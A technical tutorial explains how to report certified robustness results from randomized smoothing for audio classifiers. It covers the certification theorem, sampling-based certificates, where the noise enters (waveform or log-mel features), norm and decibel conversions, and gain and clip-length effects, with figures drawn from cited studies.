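# How to Report Certified Robustness Results from Randomized Smoothing

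## What randomized smoothing proves and what a report must say

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably stable against small changes to its input. It adds random noise to an input many times, has an ordinary classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the label with the most votes. The certified radius is a distance calculated from the size of the majority. No change to the input smaller than this radius can change the winning label.

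Papers on randomized smoothing usually report a radius, or the share of test inputs that reach a given radius. Either number depends on what the input was, which could be the pixels of a photograph, the samples of a sound wave, or features computed from the sound wave. An audio system, for example, transforms a recording several times before classifying it, and a researcher can add the noise at more than one stage.

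### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier get the input wrong. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. Audio classifiers have the same weakness. *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on two widely used audio networks using filters that make some frequency bands of a clip slightly louder and others slightly quieter, much as a different microphone would. The attacker could set only 128 numbers for one network and 64 for the other, one per frequency band. Accuracy still fell heavily on all three test collections, even with weak filters.

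An attack can prove that a classifier fails, but not that it is robust, because a stronger attack may succeed where earlier ones did not. Many defences that once looked sound have been broken this way. Researchers therefore looked for certificates, which are proofs that a classifier's answer stays the same for every change to an input within a stated set. Most early methods traced how a change could spread through a network layer by layer, and in 2019 none of them could handle networks large enough for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty because it uses only the network's outputs.

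### The theorem

The result that most later work builds on comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. It involves two classifiers. The base classifier $f$ is the ordinary model. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns whichever class $f$ chooses most often under noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c} \Pr\left[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\right], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

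The notation on the right means that every coordinate of the input receives its own independent draw of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise level. Suppose that $f$ assigns the noisy copies of $x$ to class $A$ with probability at least $p_A$, and that $p_A$ is above one half. Then $g(x+\delta) = A$ for every perturbation $\delta$ whose length is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

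Length here means the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the coordinates. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It takes a probability $p$ and returns the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a fraction $p$ of the area under the bell curve to its left.

If $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A) \approx 0.25 \times 2.326 \approx 0.58$. For images, Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps each. A radius of 0.58 allows changes a little over half as large.

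The proof rests on a worst case. Moving the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$ slides the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ without changing its shape. The only thing known about $f$ is that it labels at least a fraction $p_A$ of the original cloud as $A$. So imagine the base classifier that satisfies this condition and loses as many votes for $A$ as possible when the cloud slides. The slide takes probability away from points that lie behind, against the direction of $\delta$, and gives it to points that lie ahead. The most damaging classifier therefore puts all of its $A$ votes behind a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and none ahead of it. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma from the theory of hypothesis testing, applied to two Gaussians with different centres.) After the slide, that classifier still gives $A$ a share of

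$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and every other base classifier that meets the condition gives $A$ at least as much. The share stays above one half exactly as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the theorem. In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 leaves $A$ with at least 87% of the votes, one of length 0.5 with at least 63%, and at 0.58 the guaranteed share reaches 50% and the guarantee ends.

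A more general form of the theorem also uses an upper bound $p_B$ on the probability of the runner-up class, and gives $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$. Setting $p_B = 1 - p_A$ gives the simpler formula. Cohen and colleagues also proved that $R$ is the largest radius that can be certified without knowing more about $f$. For any perturbation longer than $R$, there is a base classifier that fits the same probabilities but whose vote changes under that perturbation.

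The proof uses no property of $f$. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this "black-box" character as the reason smoothing applies to any classifier without modification. This generality also causes the reporting problem. If $f$ begins by clipping its input, denoising it or turning it into a spectrogram, the theorem still holds, but the radius given by the formula does not show what $f$ contained or which vector received the noise.

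*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this freedom has limits. Applying a fixed operation to every noisy copy preserves the guarantee, because the operation acts in the same way before and after the slide. Discarding some copies and counting votes only among the rest can break it. Suppose a filter discards nine copies in ten and one class wins nine tenths of the remaining votes. The reported share is 0.9, but only 0.09 of all the copies both passed the filter and voted for that class, and the proof applies to the 0.09. In the paper's simplest example, with $\sigma = 1$, putting the share among the remaining copies into the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the label changes at a distance of 0.1. Using this share is safe for filters that keep a convex region of the input space, but not in general.

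### How CERTIFY turns votes into a radius

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certifier estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues do this with CERTIFY, a procedure that takes the base classifier, the noise level, the input, two sample sizes $n_0$ and $n$, and an error rate $\alpha$.

1. Draw $n_0$ noisy copies, run them through $f$, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the winner. A small $n_0$, such as 100, usually suffices.
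2. Draw $n$ fresh noisy copies and count how many of them $f$ assigns to the guessed class.
3. From that count, compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that is correct with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which works from the exact binomial distribution and so does not rely on a normal approximation that fails when the share is close to 1.
4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}$ of the bound. Otherwise abstain, which means returning no certificate.

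The second step draws a fresh sample because the sample used to pick the top class is likely to overestimate that class's probability, and reusing its votes would invalidate the statistical guarantee.

Suppose, with $\sigma = 0.25$ again, that 9,900 of 10,000 copies vote for the guessed class and that $\alpha = 0.001$. The observed share is 0.99, but the Clopper–Pearson bound is about 0.9865, and using the bound lowers the radius from 0.58 to about 0.55. If 5,100 copies had voted for the class, a majority, the bound would have been just below one half and CERTIFY would have abstained. Even a unanimous vote gives a bound slightly below 1, so the sample size limits how large the radius can be.

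With an error rate of $\alpha = 0.001$, there is at most a 0.1% chance, for each input, that unlucky noise draws lead CERTIFY to return a radius that is too large. If the bound on $p_A$ is correct, no perturbation inside the radius can change the smoothed classifier's prediction, so $\alpha$ is not the share of perturbations that may succeed.

The certificate applies to the vote, $g$, and guarantees nothing about a single run of $f$ on a clean input. It guarantees that $g$'s answer stays the same within the certified radius, but that answer may be wrong. The standard summary is therefore certified accuracy at radius $r$, the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified to at least $r$. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

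This sampling takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per input and needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph on the hardware of the time. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, say that certification still typically takes tens of thousands of passes through the network per input, and give that as a reason to replace most of the sampling with direct calculation.

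### From a sound to a vector

The theorem applies to vectors, but a sound wave is continuous. Hugging Face's *Introduction to audio data* explains that the wave has to be converted to a series of discrete values before a computer can store or process it. The result is a waveform, a list of amplitudes measured at regular intervals. The sampling rate is the number of measurements per second, and Tang's *Speech Features* gives a typical range of 8,000 to 48,000. At 16,000 per second, or 16 kHz, a one-second clip is a vector of 16,000 numbers and a five-second clip is a vector of 80,000.

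Audio software often stores these numbers on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is full scale, the largest value the format allows. Engineers commonly describe a clip's level by its peak level, which is the largest absolute value in the clip, or its RMS (root mean square) level, which is the square root of the average squared value. The RMS level follows the overall energy more closely. For a clip of $T$ samples, the norm in the theorem is $\lVert x\rVert_2 = \sqrt{T}\times\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, so it grows with the clip's length as well as its loudness.

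Gain is a constant that multiplies every sample. Normalisation sets the gain so that the audio clip reaches a target peak or RMS level. Clipping replaces every value above 1 with 1 and every value below −1 with −1, which flattens the tops of the wave and leaves the other samples unchanged. Gain is reversible if the constant was kept, but clipping is irreversible because many different waves flatten to the same result.

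Most audio classifiers first convert the waveform into log-mel features. Software cuts the waveform into short overlapping frames, measures the energy at each frequency within a frame, sums that energy in bands, and takes the logarithm. The bands follow the mel scale, which approximates how people hear pitch. The lecture slides *HG4052 · Speech Synthesis & Recognition* give the formula $m = 1127\,\ln(1 + f/700)$ for a frequency $f$ in hertz. A tone at 1,000 Hz sits at 1,000 mel, and a tone at 4,000 Hz at only about 2,150, so the bands get wider in hertz as frequency rises. The output is a grid of numbers with time along one side and pitch along the other. Nobody can recover the exact waveform from this grid, and a distance between two grids does not convert to a fixed distance between two waveforms.

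### The four-part record

In June 2026 Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, a paper for a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), set out what goes wrong when audio researchers carry the image format over unchanged. They do not dispute the theorem or add to it. Their complaint is that two audio systems can report the same radius and be certifying different things. They propose that every audio certificate come with a record of four items, written $(\rho, \mathcal{P}, \mathcal{T}, m)$:

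- $\rho$ is the recipe that turns the raw recording into the certified vector, the vector that receives the noise. It includes resampling, cropping and gain.
- $\mathcal{P}$ is the perturbation applied to that vector.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is any transformation that takes place after the noise and before the classifier, such as clipping. If there is none, the record lists the identity.
- $m$ is the scale on which the authors report the result: either the raw radius, or the radius relative to the strength of the signal, in decibels.

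For waveform smoothing, Park and colleagues fill the item $\mathcal{P}$ with the Gaussian noise, $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$. The proof uses this noise, but the certificate covers every perturbation inside an $\ell_2$ ball, including ones that look nothing like noise. A reader who sees only the Gaussian in the record has to infer this. The record also has no field for $n_0$, $n$ and $\alpha$, which the paper reports separately with its experiments.

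Three arrangements of these items are common in audio. In the table, $x$ is the waveform after resampling, cropping and gain, $z$ is its log-mel grid, and $h$ is a classifier that takes such a grid as input.

| Arrangement | Vector that receives the noise | What the classifier evaluates | What the certificate concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-gain waveform smoothing | Waveform $x$ | $f(x+\varepsilon)$ | The vote of $f$, for changes to the waveform |
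| Feature-space smoothing | Log-mel grid $z$ | $h(z+\eta)$ | The vote of $h$, for changes to the features |
| Post-processed smoothing | Waveform $x$ | $f(\mathcal{T}(x+\varepsilon))$ | The vote of $f$ preceded by $\mathcal{T}$, for changes to the waveform |

"Fixed-gain" means that the software computes the gain once, from the clean clip, and does not recompute it after adding noise. Whether a certificate applies to the waveform or to the feature space depends on where the noise is added. If it is added to the waveform, the certificate applies to the waveform, even if the classifier then computes log-mel features internally.

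### The design of the Park study

Park and colleagues tested all three arrangements on two public collections of real recordings. The first was Speech Commands, a keyword-spotting task, which they used with 12 classes, 5,074 one-second test clips and three random seeds. The second was ESC-50, which contains environmental sounds in 50 classes, such as animal noises and household sounds. ESC-50 is officially divided into five folds of 400 five-second clips. They used each fold once as the test set and averaged the results over the five folds and three seeds. All audio was mono, at 16 kHz and RMS-normalised.

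The base classifier was a small convolutional network with four blocks of layers. It computes 64 log-mel bands from the waveform, in windows of 400 samples (25 milliseconds) that advance by 160 samples (10 milliseconds). During training the researchers added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.005 to the waveforms, because a network trained without noise tends to label noisy copies badly. They certified at four noise levels, 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which range from half the training noise to four times as much. Cohen and colleagues had matched the training noise to each noise level they certified. The mismatch in the audio study does not invalidate its certificates, but it may reduce accuracy somewhat at the higher levels.

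For each certificate, the study used $n_0 = 100$ copies to choose the class and $n = 10{,}000$ to count the votes, with an error rate of $\alpha = 0.001$. Cohen and colleagues used the same error rate for images, but with $n = 100{,}000$. The study's main measure is positive-radius certified accuracy, the share of test clips that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius above zero. This measure counts a clip with a tiny radius the same as one with a large radius, so the study also reports the median radius for waveform smoothing, both raw and in decibels relative to the signal.

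## State the threat, the certified object and where the noise enters

A certificate is useful only if it covers the changes that the classifier will meet. An author should therefore start from the threat, meaning the change that the application has to withstand, and add the noise where that change enters. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They explain that the guarantee helps against an attacker only if the attacker stays within a known limit, in the same norm that the certificate uses.

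Suppose a factory listens to a pump for signs of failure. Electrical interference on the microphone cable and an intruder who edits the recordings would both change the waveform samples, so the smoothing noise should be added to the waveform. Now suppose the microphone unit computes the log-mel features itself and sends only those to a central computer. Transmission errors and small differences between two versions of the feature software would then change the features directly, so the noise should be added to the features. A waveform certificate would not cover the corrupted features, because there may be no waveform that produces them.

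Park and colleagues also recommend fixing the perturbation model first, then choosing the vector and the noise to express it. For the cable, the threat is a signal of limited $\ell_2$ norm added to the samples. The certified object is the 16,000-sample waveform after resampling and gain, together with the smoothed classifier whose prediction stays constant. The noise enters after the gain and before the feature extraction.

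Without these statements, a reader can misjudge a result. In *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, Pal and Johnson (2023) cite background noise as a reason to verify audio systems, but the perturbations they verify apply to extracted features. One of their networks classifies noise as white, pink or brown from two numbers per time step, the centre and slope of the mel spectrum. When they let the features vary at every time step by 50% of their mean value, 80.33% of the test sequences kept their label, and at 90% only 8.33% did. The paper discloses the features, but a reader who saw only "audio classifier" and "50%" could wrongly assume that the result covers recordings with loud background noise.

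### Waveform balls and feature balls

A waveform certificate covers every waveform less than $R$ from the clip. A log-mel certificate covers every log-mel grid less than $R_z$ from the clip's grid. Both sets are balls, but Park and colleagues point out that the waveforms whose grids fall inside the log-mel ball do not form a ball.

Flipping the sign of every sample in a waveform shows how far the two sets can differ. Mel energies depend on squared amplitudes, so the log-mel grid does not change, and any log-mel certificate covers the flip. On the waveform, the flip is a perturbation of length $2\lVert x\rVert_2$. This is about 253 for the one-second clips in the Park study, whose published ratios imply an RMS level of 1. The median waveform radius at $\sigma = 0.02$ was 0.064.

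In silent frequency bands, the feature ball is narrower than the waveform ball. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so feature software usually adds a small constant $\kappa$ to each band's energy $m$ and computes $\log(m+\kappa)$. Suppose $\kappa = 10^{-6}$, the logarithm is natural, and a simplified front end makes $m$ the square of a single amplitude $a$. In a silent band, a perturbation that raises $a$ from 0 to 0.001 doubles $m+\kappa$ and raises the feature by 0.69. At $\sigma = 0.02$, even a unanimous vote over the study's 10,000 copies certifies a feature radius of only 0.064, so the perturbation is far outside the feature ball even though it is far inside the waveform ball.

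Park and colleagues compared the two arrangements at $\sigma = 0.02$. On ESC-50, log-mel smoothing reached a positive-radius certified accuracy of 68.42%, against 65.53% for waveform smoothing. On Speech Commands the order reversed, with 91.59% for log-mel and 92.10% for waveform. The two guarantees in each comparison are about different objects, so these numbers alone don't show which method is better for environmental sounds or for keywords. The differences are also about as large as the reported spread of the waveform figures, which is ±2.95 points on ESC-50 and ±0.49 on Speech Commands.

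Using the same $\sigma$ does not make the two arrangements comparable, because $\sigma$ is in the units of the vector that receives the noise. On a waveform with an RMS level of 1, $\sigma = 0.02$ means noise at one fiftieth of the signal's level. On a log-mel grid, adding 0.02 to a natural logarithm multiplies the energy by about 1.02, a change of less than 0.1 decibels. In the simplified front end, waveform noise that moves $a$ by 0.02 changes the feature by about 0.04 in a loud band where $a = 1$, and by about 6 in a silent one. The vectors also differ in size: a one-second clip has 16,000 samples but only about 6,400 log-mel values (64 bands in roughly 100 frames). If the software rescales the grid before adding the noise, 0.02 corresponds to a different change in energy. An author who wants to compare the arrangements has to convert both guarantees to changes in the same vector, and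 otherwise should report them separately.

### Converting a feature radius to a waveform radius

A feature certificate gives some information about waveforms, because attacks on features can carry over to waveforms. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019) perturbed spectrograms to fool a network that takes spectrograms as input, then reconstructed audio from them and fed it to a different network that takes waveforms. The second network's mean accuracy fell from as much as 78.29% on the original audio to 27.91%.

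To carry a guarantee over, an author needs a limit on how far the feature extraction $\psi$ can stretch distances. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert \psi(x) - \psi(y)\rVert_2 \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert_2$$

holds for every pair of waveforms. *LipsAM* (2026), which designs audio networks with a controlled constant, describes it as a direct bound on how sensitive an output is to its input. The conversion takes one line. If a waveform perturbation $\delta$ is shorter than $R_z/L$, the features move by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < R_z$. They stay inside the feature ball, and the vote cannot change. A feature radius $R_z$ therefore covers every waveform change shorter than $R_z/L$, for the classifier that consists of the feature extraction followed by the smoothed feature classifier.

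The resulting radius is valid, but for log-mel features it is usually too small to use. The feature $\log(m+\kappa)$ has slope $1/(m+\kappa)$ with respect to $m$, which reaches $1/\kappa$ when the band is silent. With $\kappa = 10^{-6}$, the slope is one million. Some front ends take the logarithm of an amplitude instead of an energy, and for them the full slope applies. A feature radius of 0.064 then shrinks to a waveform radius of $6.4\times10^{-8}$, if the earlier steps preserve distances.

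When the front end uses energies, the squaring helps, because a square is almost flat near zero. The slope of $\log(a^2+\kappa)$ with respect to $a$ is

$$\frac{2a}{a^2+\kappa},$$

which peaks at $1/\sqrt{\kappa}$ when $a = \sqrt{\kappa}$. In the example $L$ is then 1,000 and the waveform radius is 0.000064. That is enough to move a single sample by about two of the 65,536 levels in a 16-bit recording, with every other sample unchanged. Smoothing the waveform directly gave a median radius a thousand times larger.

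A tighter calculation could not recover much of this loss. In a silent band, an amplitude of 0.00026 moves the feature by 0.064, so no conversion based only on the feature radius can give a waveform radius above 0.00026. Silent bands are common. Park and colleagues, for instance, pad short clips with zeros, and every band is silent in the padding.

An author can get a better conversion by changing the features. Raising $\kappa$ to 0.01 lowers the peak slope from 1,000 to 10, but it also hides quiet detail from the classifier. Some other front ends never stretch distances. *Deep Scattering Spectrum* (Andén and Mallat, 2013) analyses one that passes the sound through wavelet filters, each of which responds to a band of frequencies, and keeps only the magnitude of each output. The paper shows that neither step can increase a distance, so $L$ is at most 1 and a radius certified on those outputs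 holds unchanged for the waveform. Taking a logarithm afterwards would bring back the steep slope.

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing*, add noise to the internal vectors that a speech encoder produces in a dialogue system that listens and speaks at the same time. At a noise level of 0.25, the largest radius they can certify in that internal space is 0.616, and they certify 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5. A Lipschitz bound on the encoder converts the largest radius to about −26 dB relative to the level at which a change starts to become audible, or about a twentieth of that level in amplitude. The attacks they study range from −20 to 0 dB on the same scale, so the certificate covers none of them at full strength. They report both the internal radius and the converted one and call the guarantee a floor, as any report that makes this conversion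 should.

### Tracing a perturbation through the audio steps

A waveform guarantee for a network that takes log-mel features as input is also possible without noise, by following the perturbation through each step. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this for speech classifiers with a tool called Prover. In its threat model, an attacker can change every sample by up to a fixed amount, which gives each sample a range of possible values. Prover calculates what the network could output for any combination of values in those ranges. If the correct class always scores highest, the network is robust to every such change. This proof is deterministic and applies to the network itself, whereas randomized smoothing gives a proof about a vote, with a small chance of error.

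Most of the log-mel calculation is linear. Filtering, cutting into frames, the Fourier transform (which splits each frame into frequencies) and summing into mel bands are all matrix multiplications, which the method handles exactly. Only the squaring, which turns amplitudes into energies, and the logarithm are nonlinear, and the method bounds each between two straight lines. If a value $v$ lies between 1 and 2, a method that tracks only the smallest and largest values would record that $v^2$ lies between 1 and 4. Ryou and colleagues instead record that it lies between $3v - 2.25$ and $3v - 2$. The gap is 0.25 instead of 3, and the bounds still depend on $v$. They must also keep the lower line from falling below zero, because the logarithm is taken afterwards.

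Their measure of size compares the largest change with the largest sample in the clip $s$:

$$\mathrm{dB}_s(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|s_i|}.$$

More negative values mean quieter perturbations. At −90 dB, no sample changes by more than 0.003% of the clip's peak, which is about one level of a 16-bit recording if the clip peaks at full scale. At −80 dB, the limit is 0.01%, or about three levels.

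On recordings of spoken digits, the method verified 86% of clips at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. When Ryou and colleagues replaced the straight-line bounds on the square and the logarithm with plain ranges, the figures fell to 61% and 20%. So the treatment of the audio steps matters a great deal, even though they are a small part of the calculation. Each percentage is out of 100 clips that the network already classified correctly. The network's accuracy was 83.6%, so 86% corresponds to a certified accuracy of roughly 72% over all clips.

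*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later verified the same kind of recurrent network, including the square and the logarithm, with tighter bounds inside the network. At certain points such a network multiplies two curved functions, and the verifier has to enclose the resulting surface between two planes. Ryou and colleagues fit each plane separately, while Lin, Chen and colleagues fit the two together to make the space between them as small as possible. Their method can also fit planes on several smaller regions and combine them. The table gives the share of clips each method verified in the 2025 paper's tests.

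| Recordings and perturbation | Method of Ryou and colleagues | Joint planes | Joint planes, 16 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, −90 dB | 86% | 88% | 91% |
| Spoken digits, −80 dB | 70% | 72% | 85% |
| Speech Commands, −100 dB | 44% | 46% | 67% |
| Speech Commands, −90 dB | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Speech Commands, −80 dB | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Fitting the planes together adds at most two percentage points, or two clips in a sample of a hundred. The smaller regions add more, but at −100 dB on Speech Commands they take about thirty times as long. With all 35 Speech Commands labels, a third of the clips remain unverified at −100 dB, even though the allowed change is smaller than the rounding error in a 16-bit recording that peaks at full scale. The approach gives a guarantee on the waveform itself for a log-mel classifier, but so far only for small networks and very quiet perturbations.

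### Naming the norm

Ryou and colleagues limit the largest change to any one sample, the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Gaussian smoothing limits the $\ell_2$ norm, which combines the changes across the whole clip. The same radius therefore allows very different changes in the two norms. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01 lets an attacker change all 16,000 samples by 0.01 each, which gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.26. An $\ell_2$ radius of 0.01 allows a change of 0.01 to one sample only if the others stay the same.

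A simple inequality connects them. In a vector of $d$ numbers, a change of at most $t$ in each has an $\ell_2$ length of at most $t\sqrt{d}$. An $\ell_2$ radius $R$ therefore guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The median radius of 0.064 becomes about 0.0005 per sample for a one-second clip and 0.0002 for a five-second clip. Because the result depends on the number of samples $d$, a report that converts between norms has to give $d$ as well as both norms. Conversely, an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $t$ guarantees an $\ell_2$ radius of $t$, because no single sample can change by more than the $\ell_2$ norm of the whole perturbation.

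The conversion allows a rough comparison between smoothing and tracing. If a one-second clip has an RMS level of 1 and a peak four times that, a change of 0.0005 per sample is about −78 dB in the measure of Ryou and colleagues. This was smoothing's median radius on Speech Commands, while the tracing methods verified at most 6% of clips at −80 dB. The comparison favours smoothing, but Park and colleagues used 12 classes instead of 35, a different type of network and a guarantee that allows a small chance of error, and the peak level here is an assumption.

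### Changes that are large in every sample

An $\ell_2$ ball covers any change whose $\ell_2$ norm is within the radius, whatever caused it. Many everyday changes to a sound fall far outside the ball, even when a listener would hardly notice them.

Timing is the clearest case. A 1,000 Hz tone repeats every millisecond, so a delay of half a millisecond, or eight samples at 16 kHz, turns every peak into a trough. The change has the same L2 norm as the upside-down flip, about 253 for a one-second clip with an RMS level of 1. Reverberation also adds delayed copies of the sound. A single echo at half the original amplitude changes the clip by about 63, a thousand times the median radius of 0.064, and an echo at a hundredth of the amplitude still exceeds the radius about twentyfold. A codec, the software that compresses audio for storage or transmission, leaves an error that varies with the sound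 itself. An error at a hundredth of the signal's level would also be about twenty times the radius, and many codecs delay the signal too. Park and colleagues list transmission corruption among the threats that call for waveform smoothing. Waveform smoothing suits weak interference on the line, but the error from a codec would need to be measured before including it in the threat.

Feature space suits some of these changes better. Andén and Mallat explain that a spectrogram hardly changes when the delay is much shorter than its analysis window. They add that a slight change of speed can alter an ordinary spectrogram a great deal, because it moves high frequencies further than low ones. The wide mel bands at high frequencies absorb this movement, and before the logarithm the mel energies change at most in proportion to the change in speed. The filter attack of Dettmer and colleagues is also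 simple in log-mel features, because making a band louder adds roughly the same constant to it in every frame.

A feature certificate covers a change to the audio only if the resulting features stay inside the certified ball. A feature radius of 0.064, spread evenly over 6,400 values, allows each energy to change by less than 0.1%. Making one band 1 dB louder over 100 frames moves the features by about 2.3, roughly 36 times the radius. An author who claims that a feature certificate covers delays or filters should apply them to the test clips, measure how far the features move and compare that distance with $R_z$.

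A more direct method works for changes with only a few settings. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) covers image changes such as rotation, blur and shifts, which are also very large in pixel distance. It draws the setting at random, for example the size of the shift, rather than adding noise to the pixels. It then applies the change and takes the vote over the results, so the certificate covers a range of settings. On ImageNet, it certified 30.4% accuracy against any rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

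The method is simplest when applying a change twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. Rotation needs extra work because the software has to estimate new pixel values between the old ones, and the certificate has to allow for the error. Audio delays meet the condition if the software treats the ends of the clip consistently, since two delays add up to one longer delay. A certificate for delays could state its range in milliseconds. Reverberation and codecs are harder because their effects generally cannot be reduced to one or two settings. Li and colleagues tested only images. Where no certificate fits the threat, the author should say that the threat is not covered and report ordinary tests against it, using real room recordings or the codecs that the application uses.

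## Report the gain policy, the units and the raw radius

A certified radius is a distance in the units of the certified vector. For a waveform, those units depend on how loud the software made the clip before adding the noise. The same radius allows a perturbation twenty times larger, relative to the sound, if the clip has an RMS level of 0.05 instead of 1. Park and colleagues therefore report each waveform radius both raw and as an SNR-equivalent radius, where SNR stands for signal-to-noise ratio:

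$$\mathrm{SNR}_{\mathrm{cert}}(x,R) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\lVert x\rVert_2}{R}.$$

Every 20 dB is a factor of ten in amplitude, so at 60 dB the certificate covers perturbations up to a thousandth of the signal's norm, and at 40 dB up to a hundredth. A lower dB figure therefore means a stronger certificate, the opposite of the raw radius, and an author should say so next to the number.

Multiplying the signal by a gain $c$ while keeping the radius the same changes the decibel figure by $20\log_{10}c$. Doubling the amplitude adds about 6 dB, and raising the RMS level from 0.05 to 1 adds 26 dB.

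Changing the units can give the raw radius any value. If a researcher multiplies the clip and the noise by 32,768 and divides by the same number inside the classifier, every vote stays the same, but a radius of 0.008 becomes 262. The figure in decibels doesn't change, but converting it back into a distance requires the signal's norm. A report therefore needs both the raw radius and the decibel figure, along with the level and the number of samples.

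### The effect of clip length

At $\sigma = 0.0025$, Park and colleagues found a median raw radius of 0.007996 on both of their collections (the sampling budget makes the two medians identical). The median SNR-equivalent radius was 83.98 dB on Speech Commands and 90.97 dB on ESC-50. They attribute the difference to "different waveform energies". Judging from the published figures, the energies probably differ because of clip length rather than loudness. The last three rows of the table are calculations from those figures.

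| | Speech Commands | ESC-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length at 16 kHz | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Number of samples $T$ | 16,000 | 80,000 |
| Median raw radius $R$ | 0.007996 | 0.007996 |
| Median SNR-equivalent radius | 83.98 dB | 90.97 dB |
| Norm implied by the two medians | 126.4 | 282.7 |
| $\sqrt{T}$, the norm of a clip with RMS level 1 | 126.5 | 282.8 |
| $R/\sqrt{T}$ | 0.0000632 | 0.0000283 |

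The implied norms match those of clips with an RMS level of 1, to within rounding. The average energy per sample is the same, but ESC-50 clips are five times longer, so their total energy (the sum of the squared samples) is five times larger. This explains the 6.99 dB gap, which equals $10\log_{10}5$.

The last row is the per-sample radius from the conversion between norms, which is also the RMS level of a perturbation that uses the whole $\ell_2$ radius. For clips with an RMS level of 1, it gives the same information as the figure in decibels but is easier to compare with a noise level or a rounding error.

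Whether the ESC-50 certificates are weaker depends on the threat. An electrical hum lasts as long as the recording, so its norm grows with the clip's length, and the certificate for the longer clip covers only a quieter hum. A click lasts a few milliseconds however long the recording is, so its norm doesn't grow. A click with norm 0.005 is inside both balls, so the raw radii, which are equal, are the better comparison for this threat.

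The sampling rate matters for the same reason. Karol Piczak's *ESC-50* repository stores the recordings at 44.1 kHz, and Park and colleagues resampled them to 16 kHz. At the original rate, a five-second clip has 220,500 samples, so the same RMS level and raw radius would give an SNR-equivalent radius of 95.4 dB instead of 91.0 dB. A report should therefore give the duration and sampling rate with every radius.

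Korzh, Karimov and colleagues (2025) point out in *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* that their certification condition does not depend explicitly on a recording's length, but the relative distortion does. Their certified accuracy improved with longer recordings up to a point, then changed little. By default they certify three-second clips at 16 kHz, and their plots include radii of up to about 0.004. The main text does not state the level of the waveforms, so a reader cannot tell from it how loud a perturbation the certificate covers relative to the speech. A perturbation at a radius of 0.004 would be 94.8 dB below the speech if the clips had an RMS level of 1, but 68.8 dB below it if they had an RMS level of 0.05.

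Dividing the norm of the signal by a certified radius leaves the effect of utterance length in the result, because for a given $\sigma$ and a given share of votes the radius is the same for a short clip and a long one. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (Olivier and Raj, 2021) measures attacks with the same formula and argues that it removes the effect of length. That holds for perturbations whose norm grows with the utterance, because the norm of the signal grows too and the ratio stays about the same.

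The order of normalising and padding can also change the figure. Park and colleagues write the gain as the last step, after cropping and padding, but list normalisation first when describing their experiments. For a half-second word padded to one second, the norm is $\sqrt{16{,}000}$ if the software sets the RMS level to 1 after padding. If it does so before padding, the norm is only $\sqrt{8{,}000}$, and the same raw radius gives a figure 3 dB lower. If most clips needed no padding, a reader cannot tell from the medians which order they used.

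### Integer samples and floating-point samples

A 16-bit recording stores each sample as a whole number from −32,768 to 32,767. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes the usual conversion, in which −32,768 becomes −1.0 and 32,767 becomes 1.0, so one 16-bit step is about 0.0000305. Attack papers often keep the integers. *WaveGuard* (2021) tests its defence against perturbations of up to 500 per sample and calls that level fairly perceptible. A perturbation of 500 steps is about 0.015 after conversion, but a reader who assumed the converted scale would take 500 to be far outside the range from −1 to 1.

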